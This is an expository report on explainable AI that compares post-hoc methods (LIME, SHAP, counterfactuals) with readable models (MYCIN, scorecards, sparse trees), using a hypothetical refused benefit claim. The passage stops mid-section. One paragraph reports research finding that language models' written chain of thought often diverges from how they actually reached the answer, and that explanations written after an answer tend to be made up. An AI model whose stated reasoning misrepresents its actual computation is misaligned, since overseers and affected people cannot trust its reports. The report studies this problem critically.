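# Explaining AI Decisions Afterwards or Building the Explanation In: Trade-offs for Traceability and Oversight

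## When an explanation is made: after the decision or as part of it

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence try to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Agencies, banks and hospitals use such systems to sort claims, loans and patients, and many of the models inside them are too large for anyone to follow from input to output. Engineers can supply an explanation in two ways. They can let the model decide and then use a separate method to explain what it did. This is called a post-hoc explanation, and it cannot alter the decision. Or they can build the system to decide through steps that a person can read. Those steps form an embedded explanation, and changing one of them can change the result.

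The embedded design came first. In the 1970s a team at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections by working through if-then rules supplied by experts. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter from the team's account of the project, traces MYCIN's explanations back to a debugging aid. By 1973, typing RULE brought up the rule that the program was working on, with an English translation for physicians. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the mature version, which kept a "history tree" of each goal the program had pursued and each rule it had tried. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY to see the rule behind the question. Under that rule, a "no" would be strong evidence for one family of bacteria, given three facts already on record about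 the organism. MYCIN could replay its rules but could not explain why they were medically sound, because nobody had stored the reasons behind them. In the 2010s neural networks and other models with no readable rules came into wide use, and separate explainers spread with them. Two of the best known, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to an output. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, by Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), lists them among the methods applied to a model after training.

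### One refused claim

In a hypothetical case, a claimant with 18 months of contributions and confirmed residence applies for unemployment benefit, but a bank statement shows a payment that looks like income. The agency's system scores her claim at 0.40, below the approval threshold of 0.5, so the agency refuses it.

The steps between her application and that refusal make up the decision pipeline. Software extracted data from her documents: a number of months, a yes for residence, and a label on the bank payment. A model turned the data into a score, and a fixed rule compared the score with the threshold. A caseworker may have looked at the file before the letter went out. If the claimant appeals, another official will open the same file months later, perhaps after the agency has replaced the model.

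*XABPs* (Fettke, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automated business processes, sorts explanations by timing and purpose. Before a system runs, an explanation helps people check the model. While it runs, an explanation helps people supervise it. Afterwards, an explanation helps people audit and debug the system, and helps those affected understand what happened. In the benefit case, the agency could announce before deployment that undeclared income counts against a claim. During the decision, the system could show the caseworker that the bank payment is lowering the score, while there is still time to stop the refusal. Just afterwards, the claimant gets reasons in a letter. On appeal, the official has to find out what the system did at the time, with which model and on which data. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of AI in the public sector, notes that many policy texts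 provide for explainability without specifying whether explanations should come before or after decisions.

An explanation that arrives after the decision can still come from either design, so timing alone does not distinguish them. A letter sent the next morning may reproduce the steps that decided the case, or it may give reasons that a second program worked out overnight from the inputs and the score. The claimant would probably not notice the difference, and Sheh and Monteath (2026) warn in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that a user may have no way of telling.

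### Does changing the explanation change the decision?

A simple way to tell embedded explanations from post-hoc ones is to change part of the explanation and rerun the rest of the pipeline. If the decision can change as a result, the explanation is embedded; otherwise, it is post-hoc.

The wording needs some care because a step can affect the score without changing the decision. Changing a step might raise the score from 0.40 to 0.45, for example, and the agency would still refuse the claim. The change also has to be made in the running system. Crossing out a line on a MYCIN printout would not have changed the program's advice. But the printout was a translation of a rule the program had just used, and someone who rewrote that rule and repeated the consultation could have got different advice.

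A decision tree is a model that sorts claims through a fixed series of questions. A claim with at least 12 months of contributions, confirmed residence and a payment that looks like income ends up in a group of past claims of which 40 per cent proved valid, so its score is 0.40. Without that payment, the claim would go to another group with another score. The path through the tree is an embedded explanation, even if the tree has ten thousand branches and nobody can understand it as a whole. Sokol and Vogt (2023) use this problem in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* to argue that a transparent model is not automatically comprehensible.

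Now suppose the agency uses an opaque neural network, and a separate method ranks the inputs by their share in the score, with the bank payment first, then contributions, then residence. A list like this, with a number for each input, is called an attribution. This attribution is post-hoc because the network produced the score of 0.40 before the list existed, so reversing or deleting the list would not change the score.

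Language models that write out their reasoning step by step before they answer are harder to classify. This written reasoning, also known as chain of thought, can influence the answer because the model generates each new word based on the earlier ones, but in a given case it may not. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, propose a check on single steps that amounts to the same test: if replacing a statement with its negation leaves the answer unchanged, the statement was irrelevant. For example, one would change "the payment is income" to "the payment is not income", let the model finish, and see whether it still refuses the claim. Barez and colleagues argue from earlier experiments that the text often diverges from the computation behind the answer, so each case has to be checked before the explanation is called "embedded". Text that a model writes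 after its answer always fails the test, because changing it cannot change the answer. *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (2025) adds that this order tends to lead models to make up their explanations.

A log records the steps a system took, and editing it afterwards does not change the decision. How much a log explains depends on what those steps were. In MYCIN, they were rules with a medical meaning. In a neural network, they are an enormous number of multiplications. Sheh and Monteath point out that any program could "explain" itself by dumping the contents of its memory at every instruction. That account would be completely faithful to the process but useless as an explanation.

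The execution trace of an AI agent falls somewhere between an explanation made after the decision and one made as part of it. An agent is a system, usually with a language model at its core, that carries out a task by calling tools, and its trace is the log of its steps, tool calls, observations and changes of state. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning such traces into a structured report and a short narrative, and describes the method as post-hoc. The method compares what the agent treated as settled with the support for it in the trace. If an agent handling the benefit claim treated the payment as wages, and nothing in the trace established that, the report would flag the mismatch, but too late to affect the refusal.

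A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that a person can name, then decides from those. An opaque network reads the claimant's bank statement and outputs "undeclared income: yes", and a simple formula combines this with her contributions and residence. Changing the concept to "no" changes the score, so the explanation is embedded from the concept onwards. The step from the bank statement to the concept remains opaque. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, notes that often only part of a so-called white-box model is transparent. Here the claimant disputes whether the payment was income at all, which the model decides in the opaque step.

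Sheh and Monteath treat the distinction as a continuum, and it seems best to apply the test to each stage of a pipeline separately.

### Other names for the same divide

Other writers use "ante-hoc", "intrinsic", "interpretable by design" and "introspective" where this report uses "embedded", and the meanings of these terms vary. Sokol and Vogt find that authors use "post-hoc" fairly consistently but use "ante-hoc" for several things: models that explain themselves, systems in which the same model produces the prediction and the explanation, and models whose form respects the constraints of their field. In *Argumentative XAI*, Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021) reserve "intrinsic" for systems that natively reason with arguments, and acknowledge that their line between intrinsic and post-hoc is not crisp. The meaning of "post-hoc" also varies a little. Fettke and colleagues use it for any explanation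 that comes after execution, which would include a replay of MYCIN's rules.

Researchers also use the broader terms inconsistently. Garouani and colleagues distinguish explainability from interpretability, while Barez and colleagues use the two interchangeably. The chapter *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) originally presented a definition of interpretability as one of explainability. It also inverted a well-known taxonomy by putting explainability at the top, where the original has interpretability. Its authors corrected both errors after publication.

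### Fidelity, traceability, auditability, contestability and oversight

Arguments about the two designs usually concern one of five properties. A system can have any of these properties without the others, though people often conflate them.

Fidelity, often called faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Suppose the agency blames the bank payment in its letter and every reader finds this reasonable, but the network marked the claim down because of the claimant's postcode. The explanation is plausible but has no fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg also note that "fidelity" is used more narrowly for the share of a model's decisions that a simpler stand-in model reproduces. That measure rests on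 the assumption that two models with the same outputs reason in the same way, which is not necessarily true.

Neither design guarantees fidelity, though an explanation made after the decision can be faithful. Sokol and Vogt give the example of an algorithm that compares two neighbouring endpoints of a decision tree and reports what would have had to differ for the other outcome. Its explanation is entirely true to the tree, but covers only one case. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that claims that a method is "inherently interpretable" should face the same tests as post-hoc methods. An embedded explanation can pass the test of changing a step and still leave out something that mattered.

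Traceability is the ability to follow a decision back to the data, model version, rules and people behind it at any later stage. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, reviewers need to know which version was live, what its settings were and who approved it, but in many organisations that information is scattered across configuration files and email threads. The benefit agency could have the same problem even with a decision tree that explains its decisions with perfect fidelity, if it had since overwritten the tree and kept no copy. It could also have a complete record of the model version, the documents and the caseworker, and still be unable to explain why the network produced 0.40.

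Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can check a system's decisions against the records it leaves. According to *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), logging may be enough for traceability, but auditability also lets a third party do the checking. A system with complete logs that only the vendor can open is traceable but not auditable. An audit does not strictly need explanations. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define auditability as a capacity for independent evaluation whether or not the system is transparent or explainable, although they think both qualities help. An auditor could run a thousand old claims through the agency's opaque network and find that it refuses seasonal workers twice as often as others, without learning why it refused any of them.

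Contestability is the degree to which a person can dispute a decision on stated grounds and have a valid objection change it. Its scope is still unsettled. *Two Means to an End Goal* includes challenges by operators and third parties as well as by the person affected. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) concentrates on overturning a single decision and contrasts this with recourse, in which the person accepts the decision and looks for ways to get a better one next time. For example, a person who objects that "that payment was my sister repaying a loan" is contesting the decision, while advice to build up more months of contributions would be recourse.

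Their formal version shows what a claimant can object to. The system approves a claim if p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ is the data on file, p̂ is the model's estimate from those data and τ is the threshold. Here p̂(x̃) = 0.40 and τ = 0.5, so the system refuses the claim. The claimant can challenge x̃, because the file records a loan repayment as income. She can challenge p̂ if other equally well-supported models would have approved her claim. Or she can produce decisive evidence that the system never considered. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common post-hoc methods, including LIME, can at best show that the model is wrong somewhere in the neighbourhood of her case, which is a weak reason to reverse the decision in her own. So even an attribution with high fidelity may give her little basis for an objection. She might also win without any explanation of the model, provided that she can see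 her file and someone has a duty to correct it.

Oversight is monitoring by people who can understand, override or stop a system. If the decision tree prints its full path but the refusal goes out overnight before anyone has read it, the agency has a faithful explanation but no oversight. A caseworker who can block the refusal but sees only the number 0.40 has very little basis for deciding whether to do so. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) observes that once a human has the final say, the person contesting the decision also needs to understand how that human used the machine's recommendation, which an explanation of the model does not cover.

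## The case for explaining after the decision

Even if an opaque neural network refused the benefit claim, the agency can alter details in the claim, run it again and see how the score changes. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all work this way, but they differ in which changes they try and how they summarise the results.

Say the network has three inputs: the claimant's contributions (C), the payment labelled as income (I) and her residence (R). The table gives invented scores for her claim when only some of these inputs are filled in.

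| Inputs filled in | none | C | I | R | C, I | C, R | I, R | C, I, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so explainers usually fill the gap with values from other claims and average the resulting scores. The 0.60 is therefore roughly the network's average score across all claims.

### LIME: imitating the model near one case

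*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The method makes many copies of a case, removes parts of each at random, and runs them through the model. It then fits a simpler model to the results, counting copies more heavily the more they resemble the original. The simpler model is usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, and the weights are the explanation.

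LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). Here f is the original model, π measures how close each copy is to the case, L is the error g makes in approximating f near that case, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In the version Ribeiro and his co-authors tested, Ω caps the number of inputs the explanation may include.

The benefit claim has only eight possible copies, so the agency can try them all. Suppose it halves a copy's weight for every input left blank. The best-fitting sum then starts at 0.622, adds 0.10 for contributions, subtracts 0.367 for the payment and adds 0.05 for residence. That gives about 0.41 for the actual claim, slightly above the network's 0.40. The two differ because the payment lowers the network's score by 0.30 when it is the only input and by 0.40 when the other two are present, while a plain sum subtracts the same amount in both cases.

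The parts of an input that LIME removes can differ from the features the model computes with. A text classifier may work on long strings of numbers, but LIME can remove whole words, which a reader understands. The choice of parts also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Blanking out patches of a photograph would not reveal that rule, because the tint is everywhere.

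### SHAP: averaging over every order

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce the same kind of explanation, a starting value plus a number for each input. They set three requirements for those numbers. The numbers and the starting value must add up exactly to the model's output. An absent input must get zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its number must not fall. Only the Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members, satisfy all three. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee Shapley values, which is why the sum above differed slightly from the score.

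To compute the values, the method starts with a blank claim, fills in the inputs one at a time and records how much each one moves the score. These amounts depend on the order, so the method repeats this for every possible order and averages each input's results.

| Order | Contributions | Income | Residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, I, R | +0.10 | −0.35 | +0.05 |
| C, R, I | +0.10 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
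| I, C, R | +0.05 | −0.30 | +0.05 |
| I, R, C | +0.10 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| R, C, I | +0.15 | −0.40 | +0.05 |
| R, I, C | +0.10 | −0.35 | +0.05 |
| **Average** | **+0.10** | **−0.35** | **+0.05** |

The general formula for input i, out of n inputs, is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the score with only those inputs filled in. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in score from adding i to S. For the payment, this gives ⅓ × (−0.30) + ⅙ × (−0.35) + ⅙ × (−0.35) + ⅓ × (−0.40) = −0.35. Three inputs have six possible orders, but twenty have more than two quintillion, so software normally estimates the values.

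The attributions account for the whole fall from 0.60 to 0.40: 0.60 + 0.10 − 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40. The claimant can see that her contributions and residence counted in her favour but the payment outweighed them. If the payment was her sister repaying a loan, she knows which entry to dispute.

She still does not know whether correcting that entry would get her the benefit. To get a score for the corrected claim, the agency would have to run it separately with the income field reading "no income". Adding the 0.35 back to her score gives 0.75, but this is not the corrected score, because 0.35 is an average over six orders. The 0.80 in the table of scores is not the corrected score either, because it is for a claim with the income field left blank. The attributions also do not show the approval threshold, why the network gave the payment so much weight, or whether the payment was income.

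### Counterfactuals: finding the smallest change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different to change the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 and explains that it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000. They want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and argue that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic.

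To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an altered case x′ that makes the following as small as possible:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original case, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered case x′, and y′ is the target score, such as 0.5. The first part penalises missing the target, and d penalises changes to the original. The program gradually raises λ until the score is close enough to the target.

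The explanation depends heavily on how d measures distance, since a difference of ten is large in months of contributions but small in euros. Wachter and her co-authors therefore divide each change by the typical spread of that input and add up the results. This measure also favours explanations that change only a few inputs.

They tried it on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Even this network had 941 weights. They asked what would have to change for five students to get an average predicted grade. With a cruder measure of distance, the search produced impossible values, including earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With a better measure, it changed only the exam scores of the three white students. For the two black students, it changed both exam scores and race, which showed that the network's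 predictions depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals did not mention race, even though the same network made their predictions, so a factor's absence from a counterfactual is no evidence that the factor did not matter.

The search might find that the benefit claimant's claim would have passed if the payment had been recorded as a loan repayment, and also that it would have passed if she had made 30 months of contributions instead of 18. Both findings can be true, but only the first gives her a ground for appeal. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals, because a single one may involve a fact that is correct and that the person cannot change.

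Counterfactuals can also cover more of the decision pipeline than MYCIN's replayed rules, which started from facts a physician had typed in. If software extracts the facts as well, as it does from the claimant's bank statement, a counterfactual search can start from the statement itself and include the step she disputes. This is harder with images, because changes too small for a person to notice can completely change an image classifier's answer. A search on a scanned statement might therefore return a few altered pixels. Wachter and her co-authors accept that counterfactuals will not be reliable for such data until researchers can better describe what a realistic image is.

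### Keeping the model

The practical argument for all three methods is that the agency can keep its model. Lundberg and Lee observe that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large datasets. If the network decides more claims correctly than any decision tree, switching to a tree means wrongly refusing some people so that everyone can have a readable reason. How often such a gap exists is disputed, but where it does, a defender of post-hoc explanation can fairly ask who should suffer the extra errors.

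LIME and some versions of SHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they also work on systems that the agency bought from a vendor or installed years ago. The agency can compare two competing products by running the same explainer on both. However, it needs permission to send many altered claims through the system, and the counterfactual search described above works best with access to the model's gradients, which a vendor may refuse to give.

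Explanations of this kind can expose faults that accuracy figures do not show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94 per cent right on posts held back from training. LIME showed that it was relying on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a pattern specific to this collection and would have been useless elsewhere, and the developers could see from LIME's explanation what to fix.

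A separate explainer also lets the agency explain the same decision differently to different people. The claimant might get two counterfactuals in plain language, the caseworker a short list of attributions, and an auditor the full set for a thousand claims. If claimants find the letters confusing, the agency can rewrite the explainer without retraining the network or rechecking its accuracy. The agency could also reword a decision tree's path for different readers, but the tree fixes the path's content. Garouani and colleagues, who prefer interpretable models, still list user-friendliness among the advantages of explaining black boxes.

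Attributions suit single predictions much better than long sequences of actions. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found that SHAP and LIME gave stable rankings of inputs on an ordinary classification task. Applied to AI agents, the same methods showed which kinds of behaviour were associated with success across many runs, but could not reliably identify what had gone wrong in a particular run. A language model that checked each run's execution trace against a list of rules did better. It found, for example, that agents lost track of the current state 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. This check is also post-hoc, so the finding is evidence against using attributions on agents, but not against explaining their actions afterwards.

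### People explain themselves afterwards too

Philosophers who defend post-hoc explanation often point out that people also explain their decisions afterwards. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, imagines a council that bans tall buildings. The council could explain the ban with scans of its members' brains at crucial moments before the vote, but stating the two or three considerations that swayed the majority would be much easier and more useful. Zerilli argues that a machine doing an official's job should meet the standard we set for the official. On this view, an explanation is often good enough to assess a decision if it is brief, gives reasons in terms of something like beliefs and goals, and lets people predict what the system will do with other inputs.

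Prediction is a way to check a stated reason. If the network refused the claim because of the payment, it should tend to refuse similar claims with similar payments too. Zerilli cites a risk assessment tool used in American criminal justice that took in 137 variables, although researchers could predict its results from only a person's age and number of previous convictions.

An explanation can predict decisions correctly and still be wrong about the reason for them. Suppose again that the network is reacting to the claimant's postcode, and that people who live there often have irregular payments in their accounts. An explanation based on the payments would predict most refusals correctly, but if the claimant corrected her bank record and applied again, she would still be refused. Zerilli accepts that an explanation may be highly idealised as long as it tracks the system's behaviour. That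 standard is reasonable for judging a policy but risky for someone deciding what to put in an appeal.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes better use of the comparison with people. Experts often cannot say how they reached a judgement, and nobody can look inside their heads to check, but researchers can examine a model's internal states and rerun it as often as they like. The agency can have the network decide the same claim again with a different postcode and no memory of the first decision, which it cannot do with a caseworker. The comparison therefore supports post-hoc explanation only if somebody runs these checks.

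Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, answer the critics more directly. They grant that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model's reasoning, can be biased and can make users overconfident. They reply that human explanations have the same faults and doctors rely on them every day. They also cite practical benefits. In one study, teams of radiologists and AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system highlighted the areas of the X-ray that had influenced its output. In another, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. In other experiments they cite, some teams did worse when they had explanations. They conclude that post-hoc explanations are one useful tool among several, alongside training for clinicians, monitoring after deployment, and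 information about how the developers built and tested the system.

The reply about human faults seems weaker for a benefit agency than for a hospital. A flawed explainer can put the same mistake into every refusal letter the agency sends, while a caseworker who explains decisions badly affects only their own files.

### Relying on tested results

Some defenders also doubt that visible reasoning deserves so much weight. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. They trust these drugs because of their results. A convincing explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from patients with breast cancer because they had a plausible theory that this would prevent recurrence, which clinical trials eventually showed was wrong. When causes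 are this poorly understood, choosing a less accurate model because people can follow it may leave patients worse off.

Oh connects this to "computational reliabilism", the philosopher Juan Durán's view that people can be justified in believing a system's output because the process behind it is reliable, even if nobody can trace each step. Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, combines the two approaches. She wants practical explanations, which need not be exhaustive, to support the conversation between doctor and patient, and thorough validation in real clinics to show that the system works.

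This argument depends on knowing how decisions turned out. A hospital usually learns whether a patient had the disease, but an agency that wrongly refuses a claim may never find out unless the claimant appeals, so its accuracy figures can look better than they should. High average accuracy also would not help this claimant much, because it would make the agency more likely to be right about her but would not show whether her sister was repaying a loan.

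### An explanation given later can still be true

The post hoc explanations described here are tied to the model, although the term "post hoc" can suggest that someone made them up. A fixed formula derives exact Shapley values from the model's outputs, and anyone can put a counterfactual back into the model to see whether the decision changes. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that post hoc explanations describe what a system outputs, not how it reasons, and that they come from a separate mechanism with "no formal connection to the original model". The last claim is too strong for these methods. It fits better when an agency gives a language model the file and the score and asks it to write a plausible letter.

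Hatherley and colleagues quote a more troubling objection from Cynthia Rudin, a leading critic of these methods. She argues that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model, so nobody would need the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore get something wrong.

But an explanation can leave out detail and still be true. The omission matters only if the missing detail changes what someone should have done differently. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) gives the example of a driver who explains that the engine died because he forgot to press the clutch. His explanation is true, though it leaves out almost everything about how the car works. The ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them, yet it explains the behaviour of many gases well. Where the attraction matters, the law fails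 and might wrongly suggest that lowering the temperature would have prevented an explosion.

Oh proposes the term "bounded factivity" for explanations that are true within limits that their makers state openly. His main example is a study in which researchers trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. Post-hoc methods highlighted fat cells near clusters of insulin-producing cells. The researchers then measured the distances and found that these clusters lay significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. The explanation gave them a hypothesis they could test on the tissue, whether or not the explanation described the model perfectly. Oh acknowledges that this is a single case and that he has not made "bounded" measurable.

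Unlike those researchers, a benefit claimant wants to know about the model itself. Oh argues that an interpretable model is also an approximation, since it simplifies the world just as a post-hoc explanation simplifies a model. That is true, but a decision tree's mistakes about the world are part of how it decided her case, and the path through the tree shows them. A post-hoc explanation can add its own mistakes, and the claimant can't tell whether a mistake came from the model or from the explanation.

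So somebody has to test the explanation, and the test depends on the method. A counterfactual is the easiest to check, because the tester only has to relabel the payment, run the claim again and see whether the score passes 0.5. For LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how closely the simple model matches the original on the altered copies, and showing the user the result. Attributions need more care, because they can add up to the right total and still be wrong. If the agency swapped the numbers for the payment and residence, the total would still be 0.40, but the letter would wrongly lead the claimant to prove where she lives.

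## The case for models that can be read directly

The agency would not have to test explanations against its model if people could read the model itself. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use a readable model for high-stakes decisions whenever it is accurate enough. Her examples come mostly from criminal justice, medicine and lending. The argument also applies well to benefit claims, because a wrong refusal can leave someone unable to pay rent and much of the evidence is already recorded in structured fields such as months of contributions.

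### Rudin's argument

Rudin uses "explanation" for a second model meant to reproduce most of the first model's behaviour. A perfect copy would make the first model unnecessary, and any other copy must differ from the first model on some claims. If the copy matches the network on 90 per cent of claims, one claimant in ten gets an explanation that does not fit her decision. Nobody can tell from the letters which claimants those are, so Rudin concludes that no claimant can rely on the explanation.

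Even a second model that always gave the same result as the first might do so for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model could use race to imitate a tool that does not use it. Rudin prefers to call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

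This reasoning applies to LIME, whose explanation is a stand-in model, but not to a counterfactual, which makes one claim about the model and can be entirely true. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because the easiest change differs from person to person. One loan applicant might find it easier to save more, another to find a better-paid job, and the lender does not know which. This matters to someone who wants a better result next time, but less to the benefit claimant, who is disputing a fact.

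Rudin also gives practical reasons. An agency with an opaque model and an explainer has two programs to debug. Staff may not know what the opaque model leaves out. COMPAS, for example, does not consider the seriousness of the current offence, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not realise this. Long lists of inputs also make mistakes more likely. If people filling in the 130 or more entries for COMPAS got 1 per cent of them wrong, more than half of the forms would contain an error.

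Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when a readable one performs equally well. The agency could therefore keep its network if the network decided more claims correctly than a readable model. A weaker version of the rule would make organisations that introduce opaque models report how accurate readable ones are. Rudin says she has yet to meet a high-stakes problem that needs a fully opaque model, though she accepts that some may exist. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results and then correcting the data.

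### Many good models for the same data

Why should a readable model be accurate at all? Rudin's answer starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The "Rashomon set" contains all the models that are nearly as good as the best one:

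{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f on the data, f* is the best model, and θ is the extra error the agency would tolerate. If the best model gets 12 per cent of claims wrong and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that gets at most 13 per cent wrong.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains why a large set of models should contain simple ones. The argument assumes that every complicated model has a simple one within a small distance δ. If we fit as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as possible into the set, each centred on a complicated model, then each ball also contains a simple model. A set with room for four balls therefore has at least four simple models, and this minimum rises as the set gets larger.

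*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise in the data makes good readable models easier to find. When outcomes are partly unpredictable, a very flexible model learns chance patterns in the data, so developers have to use simpler models, and more of those perform about equally well. The paper adds that the effect may be weaker for problems without noise. Good readable models should therefore be more common for predicting rearrest or loan default, where much depends on chance, than for recognising objects in clear photographs.

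The proof relies on the assumption that a simple model is always close by. "Simple" can also mean a polynomial of lower degree, which few caseworkers could read. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) acknowledges that proving that a readable model exists in a particular set is hard in general, and that finding one can be harder still. The agency would have to try to find one without a guarantee that it exists.

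In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a well-known competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model to predict loan default and then explain it. According to Rudin, readable models performed just as well on the data, and one of them won a prize even though the organisers had not asked for readable models.

The Rashomon effect also creates a problem for readable models. Two of them may be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a claimant near the threshold, and reading the one the agency chose would not reveal this. Rudin sees the choice as an advantage, since experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. That is reasonable when designing a system, but a claimant whom the other model would have approved has reason to complain.

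### Scorecards, sparse trees and additive models

A scorecard gives points for a few facts and adds them up. Criminologists used one in 1928 to predict who would violate parole, and doctors have since developed hundreds. Suppose the agency replaced its network with this one, and approved claims that score 2 or more:

| Item | Points | Claim as recorded | Income entry removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or more months of contributions | +3 | +3 | +3 |
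| Recorded income | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Confirmed residence | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | | **−1** | **4** |
| **Decision** | | **Refuse** | **Approve** |

The claimant can work out for herself that removing the income entry would get her the benefit. She could not work this out from the network's attributions, because they were averages.

Anyone can also check the whole policy, since three yes-or-no items allow only eight kinds of claim. The scorecard approves the two with enough contributions and no income, whether or not residence is confirmed. Residence therefore never changes a decision, even though it adds a point. If the law requires residence, the scorecard is wrong, and a careful official could find the error by hand before the agency used the scorecard.

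People used to choose the points by hand, and one of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying. RiskSLIM, an algorithm from her group, chooses them from data. It picks whole-number points from −10 to 10 that minimise the prediction error plus a penalty λ for each item used, so it includes an item only if that reduces the error by more than λ. One of its scorecards estimates the risk of rearrest within three years from five items about age and previous arrests. The lowest total, −1, means a risk of 11.9 per cent, and the highest, 4, means 95.3 per cent.

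A sparse decision tree has only a few conditions. Older methods build trees one condition at a time, choosing whichever helps most at that point, and can end up with 200 conditions when five would be enough. Newer methods search for the whole model that best balances accuracy and size. CORELS does this for rule lists, which are closely related to trees. It applies a penalty, λ, for each rule, so if λ is 0.01, it adds another rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. For data from Broward County in Florida, it produced a three-rule model that predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences.

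Those rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data. This is limited evidence against neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. But it shows that a secret tool with more than 130 inputs can be no more accurate than a few lines of text.

An additive model replaces fixed points with curves:

score = b + f₁(contributions) + f₂(income) + f₃(residence)

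Here b is a starting value, and each f can take any shape the data support. The agency can graph each f and read off its effect. The scorecard deducts five points for any income, whether €40 or €1,400, but an additive model could deduct more as the amount rises. Explainable Boosting Machines, a popular type of additive model, learn the curves from many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They can also include terms for pairs of inputs. That would help with the agency's data, because in its network the payment had a larger negative effect when contributions and residence were on file than when it was on its own.

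*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 methods and notes that people can read these models in different ways. Someone can work through a small tree from start to finish. With an additive model, they can understand each part separately but may struggle to hold 30 graphs in mind at once. In the comparison, models built to be as small as possible took much longer to train.

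### Concept bottleneck models

All of these models need inputs that mean something. The scorecard can deduct points for income only after something has read the bank statement and decided that the payment was income. A concept bottleneck model includes that step. With x for the raw input, g for the part that predicts the concepts and f for the part that decides from them, it works like this:

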